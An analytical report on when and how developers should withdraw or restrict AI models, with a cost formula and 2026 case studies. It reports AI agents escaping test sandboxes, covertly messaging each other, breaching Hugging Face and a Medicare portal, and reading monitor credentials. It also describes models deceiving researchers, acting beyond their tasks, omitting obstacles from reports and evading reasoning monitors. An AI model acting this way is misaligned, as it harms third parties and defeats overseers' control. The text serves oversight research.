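Restricting what a model will do, without withdrawing it, can have the same effect. In early 2023 Replika, an AI companion app, temporarily removed erotic role-play after complaints about sexually aggressive content. The app kept running, and users still had their companion's name and history. Even so, The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* describes a study in which almost all respondents said the ban had damaged their well-being and their connection to the AI. They were describing their own feelings about a feature they had relied on, so strong answers were likely.

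Users' attachment to a model can also obstruct its withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal, and who considered the attachment itself a safety problem. OpenAI rolled back a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and a few months later it gave in to users who wanted the model kept. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was harming people, some of those harmed would probably have been among the protesters. Such protests would make a developer slower to act and a temporary suspension harder to sustain.

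### What a fallback model replaces

For most requests, a fallback model replaces the withdrawn one well enough. Someone who wanted help with a letter on the night of June 12 could get it from Opus 4.8. But the fallback can't replace whatever the withdrawn model did better than any other, which is presumably why customers paid extra for Fable 5.

It also doesn't replace testing. A company that has checked how one model handles its customers' complaints knows very little about how another will. Instructions refined for one model can produce worse answers from its replacement, and the company may notice only after some wrong answers have gone out.

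A fallback model doesn't replace a relationship either. Critics of GPT-5 called it cold and robotic, and one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* didn't care whether the new model was smarter. The title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, suggests that the newer ones weren't measurably less empathetic. If so, a fallback could pass all its developer's tests and still not comfort people who miss the old model.

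Choosing a fallback is harder when the problem is a dangerous ability. If Heron's replacement is equally good at finding flaws in water-utility software, customers can switch to it without losing anything, and so can attackers. The ideal fallback would match Heron at everything except the dangerous task. That is barely possible with hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it is almost the same work as finding one to exploit it. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July is a compromise of this kind, and McCann expects it to push developers onto the weaker model more often in work close to biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

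A fallback model from the same company can fail along with the original, because one order or one jailbreak may affect both. Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that a frontier model "can now go dark on a government's word" and that customers should write a second model into their contracts. A second model from a different supplier would be safer.

### Limiting dependence beforehand

One response to these harms is to withdraw models less readily, as Anthropic argued in June. The harms are certain and immediately affect a great many people who did nothing wrong, while the benefit is a prediction, and it shrinks as people switch to substitutes. Repeated false alarms would also lead customers to keep their own copies of models, or developers to hide problems.

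Others think the disruption from a withdrawal mainly shows that customers should prepare for one. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that an ordered shutdown could threaten business continuity, and suggests that companies keep a redundant system that can switch to another model immediately. *The Fall of an Algorithm* recommends that the owners of algorithms minimize dependencies, and plan and budget for the system's removal. On this view, a very disruptive withdrawal is evidence that somebody skipped an earlier and easier step.

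The second argument is stronger for businesses and public services. Most of the harm to them comes from surprise, and a tested alternative removes much of it. Preparing once is also easier than arguing in every emergency about whether customers can stand the interruption. But keeping two models tested costs money every month, and small firms, which have the least to spare, may reasonably gamble that nobody will withdraw the model they use. A back-up also doesn't help someone who is attached to a particular companion. Developers can help those users much earlier, through how they design and market the model and whether they warn people that it won't last.

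The chance that harm would simply move elsewhere is a better reason to leave a model available than the disruption a withdrawal would cause. Preparation can reduce the disruption to customers, but if nearly all the harm would move elsewhere, even a withdrawal they barely noticed would achieve almost nothing.

The most complete protection against losing a model is to download one, but preparing this way makes the original problem worse. AISI lists this protection among the benefits of open-weight models, since users can depend on a model that a provider can't change or take away. A company that moved its work to GLM-5.2 after June 12 would have been protected from the next order. If enough companies did the same, their spending would lead to better open-weight models, which would give attackers better substitutes the next time a developer withdrew a dangerous model.

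## When is complete withdrawal better than a staged response?

Complete withdrawal is better than a staged response when partial measures would allow enough harm to outweigh the extra disruption of withdrawing the whole model. This is most likely when nobody knows how well the partial measures work, or when the system causes the harm by itself, so there is no attacker who would switch to a substitute. If a developer can show that a narrow restriction stops nearly all the harm, complete withdrawal usually causes more disruption than the remaining harm justifies.

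### The deployment corrections toolkit

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for everything a developer can do about a dangerous model that is already in use. Their 2023 handbook lists twenty measures in five groups, ordered roughly from mild to severe. Developers can combine measures or skip the milder ones.

The mildest measures restrict users. The company behind Heron could block the accounts or network addresses of people who misuse it, or keep an allowlist so that only approved customers get access. An allowlist is more useful in an emergency because the company can cut off everyone else without first identifying the attackers. Both methods require the company to know its customers, which is hard when people reach Heron through another firm's app.

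The company can also cap the number of prompts, users, calls Heron makes to outside software, or applications that other firms build on it. These caps work well against somebody running thousands of agents at once, but they barely slow down an attacker who needs one piece of working code.

Seven of the twenty measures restrict what the model can do. The company can shrink Heron's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so that it loses track of long tasks. It can restart conversations after a set number of prompts, stop customers from training Heron further, or filter out dangerous answers such as malware. It can limit how many users a single running copy serves, or let Heron answer questions but not carry out tasks. It can also try to train the dangerous ability out, though O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual method only steers a model away from dangerous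 answers, leaving the ability there for a jailbreak to bring out.

Next, the company can restrict how Heron is used by forbidding high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, offering narrower versions for particular jobs, or cutting off its access to tools such as a web browser. The last group of responses is shutdown, which covers taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and placing a moratorium on its return.

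A company can withdraw a model from some customers and keep it running for others. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company that finds somebody using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model running for an allowlist of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

### Cautions about shutdown, and a case for it

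O'Brien and colleagues point out that emergency shutdowns are common where continued operation could be catastrophic, as in nuclear plants and stock exchanges. But they warn that shutting down an AI model is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor. A careful company may also lose ground to less careful competitors, and they suggest that regulators, industry standards or financial incentives may have to offset this disadvantage. They worry that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica were easy to switch off because they had been public only briefly.

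The handbook also includes an invented case in which complete withdrawal is right. Somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model from Company B. People use the leaked model to write prompts that bypass the filters on Company C's even stronger model, faster than Company C can repair the filters, and the stronger model starts giving out instructions for an airborne form of rabies. Company C considers keeping access for allowlisted customers, but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. A partial withdrawal would fail because the same ability that defeated the filters would also defeat the allowlist.

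The handbook covers models already in service. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, also requires safeguards while a sufficiently dangerous model is still in development.

Developers can now also stop a single session rather than withdraw a whole model. OpenAI has described a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user lets the agent continue. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying tasks in which the agent had misbehaved.

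The third change is to treat the AI system as a possible opponent. Automatic circuit breakers may be enough for accidents, but Gruetzemacher recommends gradually escalating measures against a system that deliberately resists control, because such a system adapts to each response. But this adaptation is also a reason to doubt gradual escalation, because each mild step gives the system time to prepare for a harsher one. Gruetzemacher warns, for example, that a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices.

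### Speed, certainty, cost and information

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, without first understanding the attack. Blocking an account or lowering a cap is just as quick, but a restriction aimed at one danger takes longer because the developer usually has to build it. Anthropic, for instance, trained the classifier that replaced the Fable 5 suspension while the model was offline. So a suspension can be useful even when the developer expects to settle on a partial measure, because it covers the time needed to build one.

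A complete withdrawal is also easier to verify than a filter. Heron's maker can send a request from an ordinary account and confirm that it fails. To test a filter, the company has to guess what attackers will try, and they may try something it didn't anticipate.

Partial measures disrupt customers less than a withdrawal does, but they have drawbacks of their own. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on Astra, its most capable line of models, could interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users may be able to review the action that triggered a pause and continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a task run through the programming interface stops instead. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical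 capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. The drawbacks of a withdrawal should therefore be weighed against those of the partial measure, which may be substantial.

Keeping a system running can provide information about an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues explain that cybersecurity teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder so that they can find out who he is, what he wants and how to keep him out. Heron's maker might likewise read an attacker's requests to learn which utilities he is targeting, and then warn them. After a suspension, the company could still study the model in its own laboratory, but it would learn nothing more about the attacker.

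Leaving a system running in order to learn from it is only worthwhile if somebody is watching it and reports problems promptly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching Australian health spending got into four government systems after running into obstacles, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report it.

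A staged response can also stop too early. Suppose Heron's maker lowers the cap on prompts on Monday, blocks forty accounts on Wednesday and tightens the filter on Friday. Each step is more disruptive than the one before, and after each one the company has a reason to believe it has done enough. An inadequate filter looks the same as an adequate one until an attack succeeds. Withdrawing Heron on Monday might prove to be an overreaction, but it would keep the attackers from returning through new accounts.

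### A decision rule

A simple formula can combine these considerations. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that Heron creates a 0.1% chance each day of an attack that would cost $50 billion. The expected harm per day, H, is then $50 million. If Heron were unavailable, a share s of that harm would occur through substitutes instead. A filter on Heron would stop a share e of the harm done through it.

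In this example, half of the harm blocked on Heron moves to other models (s = 0.5), and the filter blocks 90% of the harm (e = 0.9). If the company does nothing, the expected harm is $50 million a day. If it withdraws Heron, half of that moves to other models, leaving $25 million. If it installs the filter, $5 million gets past it and half of the $45 million it blocks, or $22.5 million, moves to other models, leaving $27.5 million. Withdrawal therefore prevents $2.5 million a day more than the filter does.

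In general, complete withdrawal prevents H(1 - s)(1 - e) of extra harm. It is better when this exceeds the daily losses it causes customers, defenders and the developer beyond those the filter would cause.

| Expected harm per day | Filter stops 90% | Filter stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No action | $50 million | $50 million |
| Filter only | $27.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Complete withdrawal | $25 million | $25 million |
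| Extra harm prevented by withdrawal | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

If withdrawing Heron costs $6 million a day more than filtering it, the company should keep a filter that stops 90% of the harm, but withdraw the model if the filter stops only half. The two options break even when the filter stops 76%. A developer would struggle to tell a 70% filter from an 80% one, so in a case like this the formula mainly shows that people should be debating how effective the filter is.

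The share of harm that would move to substitutes matters just as much. If 90% would move, the two thresholds fall to $0.5 million and $2.5 million, and even modest disruption would justify keeping the model running. If none would move, the thresholds double to $5 million and $25 million.

When the danger comes from the system's own behaviour, s is probably close to zero. Criminals who lose access to one model will look for another, but when an agent breaks into a company while trying to finish its task, nobody is seeking a replacement to continue the break-in. The exception is a customer whose program switches to a fallback model with the same fault. Other things being equal, the case for complete withdrawal is therefore stronger for a misbehaving agent than for a chatbot that criminals find useful.

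### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a value for e, but developers rarely have a good one. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate can't be used directly as e, because it is a share of requests and an attacker can send more than one. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so the true share of harm prevented could be well above or below 91.5%. It could also collapse quickly if somebody published a reliable jailbreak.

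Uncertainty is a good reason for a short suspension. Suppose Heron's maker thinks its filter is equally likely to stop 90% or 50% of the harm, and needs three days of testing to find out which. On average, the filter would stop 70%, so withdrawal would prevent an extra $7.5 million of harm a day and cost $6 million a day. The company should suspend Heron for the three days and bring it back if the filter stops 90%.

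The formula also uses one value of s for all attackers, although those who get past a filter are probably the most skilled and the best at finding substitutes. If 90% of the harm they would do moves elsewhere, withdrawing Heron prevents only $0.5 million more harm a day than the 90% filter does. This favours the staged response, provided the filter stops everyone else.

An expected loss doesn't show whether the harm can be undone. A large economy could probably bear a steady loss of $50 million a day. But if that figure comes from a 0.1% daily chance of a $50 billion disaster, the chance of the disaster happening within a year is about 31%, and it might kill many people. By contrast, customers who lose Heron for a week can have it back the next. A government could reasonably pay well over the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster, so the formula understates the case for withdrawal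 in such cases.

Repeated false alarms, however, weaken the case for complete withdrawal. The 0.1% already accounts for the chance that any one alarm is false, but the formula covers only a single decision, so it omits how one alarm affects the response to the next. After four needless suspensions in a year, Heron's customers might move to open-weight models, and its own staff might start explaining alarms away.

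### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI had to choose between complete and partial measures several times in the second half of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking, the top level of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

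Instead of shutting Astra down, OpenAI paused only the internal work that fell short of new security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

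OpenAI had already paused more than this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first.

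By the formula, OpenAI had good reason to pause everything. The danger came from the agents themselves, so s was close to zero, and the company had just learned that its isolation was worse than it had believed. But OpenAI couldn't find out whether Astra was Critical without running it, and the safety research also required the model. Limiting the work to environments that met the new standard was a reasonable compromise if the standard was high enough.

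OpenAI's staged response seems to have been too limited for its training as a whole. In August the company had isolated its higher-risk work from the internet. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after another escape, as etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reported. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The August controls may have prevented other escapes that nobody heard about, but the company still had to take a harsher step.

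### Staged release as a precaution

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws in a newer set of problems. OpenAI released it that month anyway, but gave the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers. The Daybreak Blue programme would then extend them to more defenders.

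In a staged release, the developer starts with tight limits and loosens them as evidence comes in, the reverse of a staged response. Withholding a feature that nobody has used doesn't break any customer's product, so it avoids most of the disruption that O'Brien and colleagues worry about. If the developer has misjudged the danger, it can leave the limits as they are.

The weakness is that a few dozen trusted testers won't try everything that millions of users will, and an uneventful month with them is weak evidence of how criminals would use the same features. Defenders outside the group also have to wait for access. Most of the evidence that the rest of Astra was safe enough came from OpenAI, which had a financial interest in releasing it. In one test, the company gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this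 in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI still monitored all public use of Astra with tools, despite the significant computing this required, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on that result alone.

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, told reporters that the model wasn't ready and had got worse in two respects, which the company described as staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done.

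The formula supports this decision more clearly than any of the others. The faults were in the model's own conduct, so withdrawing it would have shifted hardly any of the harm to a substitute. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only an improvement they had not yet received. Partial measures would have been unusually hard to trust, because it is harder to check whether a restriction is effective when the model misreports its work.

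On November 17, seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test on recent browser flaws, the new Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits on hacking help, and admitted that this restricts legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

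The faults haven't gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, records that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, though it may be milder. The new models were also easier to jailbreak at first, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. On most other tests of whether they behave as intended, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. So cancelling the release gave OpenAI time to return to roughly the earlier standard, with tighter limits on a model that is better at hacking.

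In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the safety report, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that in some tests the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If he is right, e will fall as models improve, and developers will have to withdraw models in cases where a monitor would have been enough a year earlier.

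### Acting first and investigating later

One view is that a developer should stop a suspicious system at once and investigate afterwards whether that was necessary. Unlike a pause, some harms can't be reversed, and an agent may finish its work before anybody has gathered the evidence. Other industries already do this. In 2020 AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines or treatments when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. Any production-line worker at Toyota can pull a cord to halt the line. O'Brien and colleagues offer both as models for AI companies.

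People also tend to wait too long. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Stopping an AI model used by millions usually takes permission and expertise, which pressing the button did not.

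OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule for its own training and testing. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an agent could still go on for an hour.

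The main objection is that needless stops do harm too. Stopping an escalator without cause can injure riders. Restarting can also be much harder than stopping. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials, and Fable 5 took hours to switch off and nineteen days to bring back. A precaution has serious drawbacks if anyone can trigger it on thin evidence but only a long investigation can end it. A stop also alerts an attacker whom the developer might have identified by waiting, and it sends customers to competitors who don't stop.

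A developer can tolerate more false alarms if each stop is smaller. Pausing one agent's session delays someone by a few minutes, while withdrawing a model takes it away from every customer. It also helps to decide in advance what evidence will end the stop. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments and found that none fully explained when a halted AI system may resume.

The worry about competitors is harder to answer, because a careful company is at a disadvantage unless everyone follows the same rule. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 while competing fiercely with Anthropic, so that disadvantage isn't always prohibitive. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it might have hesitated longer over a model that customers were already paying for.

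Heron's maker might reasonably watch the attacker for a day if he is still trying to get into a water utility's network. Once he can reach the pumps, stopping him matters much more than identifying him, and the company should cut him off even if it never learns who he is.

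## What must be in place for removal to come early enough?

Heron's maker can cut an attacker off before he reaches the pumps only if someone notices him, understands what he is doing and has permission to act. In the incidents of 2026, these steps usually took much longer than the shutoff itself.

### Four parts of response time

Response time runs from when a system begins doing something dangerous until the last dangerous copy has stopped. In that time, a monitor or a person must notice the problem and raise an alarm, responders must confirm that the alarm is real and learn roughly what is behind it, somebody with authority must decide to order a stop, and the order must be carried out. Removal comes early enough if these four steps together take less time than the system, or the person using it, needs to do the harm.

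Suppose an attacker using Heron needs eight days to get into a water utility. The company reviews its logs once a week, its analysts take two days to investigate an alarm, its managers take a day to agree on a suspension, and its engineers carry it out in an hour. In the worst case the response takes ten days and an hour, which is too long. A switch that suspended Heron in one minute would save only 59 minutes, so the response would still come too late. Reviewing the logs every day would cut the worst case to four days and an hour, soon enough to protect the utility.

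This sum assumes that the company goes through each part once. If the responders investigate an alarm and let the system keep running, the response starts again at the next alarm, and the attacker gains all the time in between. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### Hugging Face, May to July

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. The agents were working in training and testing environments that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the open internet. They could download software packages from one internal server. They learned to use this server to leave each other messages, and to get online by exploiting flaws in its software. The dates below are in universal time.

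| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent with internet access it shouldn't have | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test can continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | Responders find an intruder's changes on the server and take it offline | 6 before |
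| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | 3 before |
| July 11 | Agents get secret data out of Hugging Face's servers for the first time | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alarm, and responders start stopping the tests | 8 after |
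| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down the whole family of models | 12 after |
| July 29 | Staff find one more version still running and shut it down | 18 after |

Monitoring raised an alarm on June 27, and responders confirmed most of what was happening. They traced the alarm to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The staff on call still saw no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders repaired the server but let the tests resume two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

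Hugging Face needed less time, although it was under attack over a weekend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. It isn't clear when those two days began. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", while OpenAI's log shows the agents at work from Saturday to Monday.

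OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its second alarm at 12:03 on July 19, while agents were moving through the company's own systems. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. The alarm came at about five on a Sunday morning in California, which may explain some of the delay.

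Stopping the tests was also quicker than stopping the model. OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives on July 25, but the version that staff had missed was still running four days later. So carrying out a shutdown isn't always quick. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from customers within hours because their requests all came through a few entry points, but a company's internal copies can be running in many experiments that no single person tracks.

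Nearly everything known about the missed chances comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside review, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June decision to let the test continue and the response on July 19.

### Incidents that companies found afterwards

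The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, a website with statistics on the country's public health insurance, went unnoticed for much longer. On November 23 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the order of events.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Australia's Medicare portal between 4 and 5 am on June 19, Australian time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, giving the date as June 18, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of old training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10.

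The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 36 hours later, began testing the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15, and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day.

That makes 88 days in all. Noticing took up to 54 days, about 60% of the total. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the Australians, who did everything else in less than six days. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

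The agent's session had presumably ended long before, so what needed removing was the flaw in the portal, which anyone else who found it in those 88 days could have used. This case also shows that response time can include the time one organisation takes to notify another. When one notices the danger and only the other can remove it, nothing else can start until the first tells the second.

OpenAI seems to have drawn that lesson. On September 18 an Australian ministerial aide, citing news reports, wrote that the company would now publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The Medicare email had taken about twenty business days.

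On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure, but it is harder in this case to separate the time Anthropic took to notice from the time it took to investigate. Meta made a similar admission about its own testing, and both announcements came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because the attack had prompted it to go back through its records. Other companies may have done the same, in which case similar incidents from before the summer could still be undiscovered in some company's logs.

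### Why an alarm doesn't lead to a stop

For the Medicare portal, the slowest step was noticing the problem, while at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack and in the dispute over Fable 5, it was deciding what to do.

An alarm is easy to explain away when it resembles something ordinary. Perez describes the 2014 leak that killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Operators in the control room received high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The staff who saw OpenAI's June alarm were in a similar position, because agents taking a hacking test can be expected to behave like hackers. The staff had correctly identified the cause, which probably reassured them.

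False alarms make this worse when dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. It flags all ten, along with one in every thousand harmless runs. Responders then get about 1,010 alarms a day, 99% of them false. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes about 500 hours of work a day. A team with that workload will soon spend only a few minutes on each alarm and miss some of the ten dangerous runs.

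The company could instead have the monitor pause every flagged run until someone reviews it. In this example, that would interrupt about 0.1% of the day's runs, which a developer could easily tolerate. But pausing single runs is less effective when agents cooperate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and shared stolen credentials on their message board, so pausing the agent that found a credential would not have stopped the others from using it.

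OpenAI argues that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. People had also received an alarm two weeks before the break-in and took no decisive action. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is probably the more useful change. It requires staff to pause any activity that triggers an alarm unless they can show the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so the rule would have required a pause.

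The rule would also have helped on July 19. If sending the alert and checking it had each taken half an hour, OpenAI would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

### How often people stop a harmful system

Perez collected about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm and had two AI models from different developers classify them under rules he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, cases of false information and of economic or social harm mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution to use it, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

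These figures can't show how often people withdraw a system before it does harm, because such collections include an incident only after the harm, so a model that a developer quietly shelved would never appear. The 80% also depends on how accurately two AI models read the incident reports, though agreement between models from different laboratories gives some protection against one model's quirks.

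*The Fall of an Algorithm* has a similar limit, because in all 40 of its cases people were already calling for the algorithm's removal. It divides those campaigns into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Dissemination and dialogue, in which critics publicise the problem and argue with the owner, come between knowing that a system is harmful and deciding to stop it. A developer that finds a fault in its own model can skip both phases, which is a large advantage if it acts promptly.

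### What developers have promised

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. METR describes the deployment conditions as a commitment to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready.

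Such promises work much better for deciding whether to launch a model than for deciding whether to withdraw one. If Heron passes every test in April and a jailbreak appears in May, a company that promised only to hold back unsafe releases has kept its promise and may still have no plan for withdrawing the model. Nine of the policies also cover when the company will test its models, including some testing after release, but more testing only helps the company notice the problem.

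Anthropic was among both the nine and the eight. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The worry about less careful competitors is a serious argument for this change. But leading companies rarely have a large lead, so the pledge no longer applies in the conditions where it would most often be needed. The change covers developing new models, not withdrawing old ones, but a company could make the same argument against withdrawing a product that customers can replace with a rival's.

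In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with other public documents, to model a typical leading developer and examine who could take each safety decision. The documents covered access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they identified someone who could expand the company's own use of a model, by allowing it temporarily before an audit, and no one with the authority to pause or restrict that use.

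The researchers note that companies may have such a person and not disclose it. OpenAI's plans after the July attack suggest that at least one company hadn't settled the matter. In August it was still writing a protocol to clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system or restore it, and still building tools to find and halt tests across the company. It didn't introduce Control Room until November.

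### Reasons to wait

A developer that withdraws a model early loses sales and customers to its rivals and can't point to the disaster it prevented. The people who raise the alarm also take a risk, because others can see a needless stop and trace it to them, while a danger they miss usually does no harm.

Insiders take the problem of rivals seriously. Perez recounts that in July nearly 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. He points out that such proposals address how fast companies build new systems, but not how anyone would stop one that is already running.

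Companies sometimes stop at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It also ended all work on the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in the summer, it had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest.

None of these decisions withdrew a product that customers were already using. Anthropic did so in June, but only under a legal order. No leading developer is known to have voluntarily withdrawn its best-selling model from all users because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

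Money doesn't explain the June 27 decision either. The test was internal and used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so stopping it for a day would have cost very little. The staff seem to have let it run because they thought they understood it, and better incentives would not have corrected that belief.

### Six conditions for early removal

Monitoring has to be faster than the system it watches. OpenAI's goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, because three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in. It would be far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds, and Carlucci and colleagues list this mismatch among the gaps in published safeguards. Actions that fast have to be checked before they happen, for example by a second model that reviews an agent's riskier commands.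 OpenAI already offers such a reviewer to customers but wasn't using it in its July tests. In preliminary experiments, the company found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs OpenAI checked.

Developers also need to agree in advance on what will make them stop, and an agreed trigger is useful if it takes effect at the first warning. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. But the first crash had come more than four months earlier.

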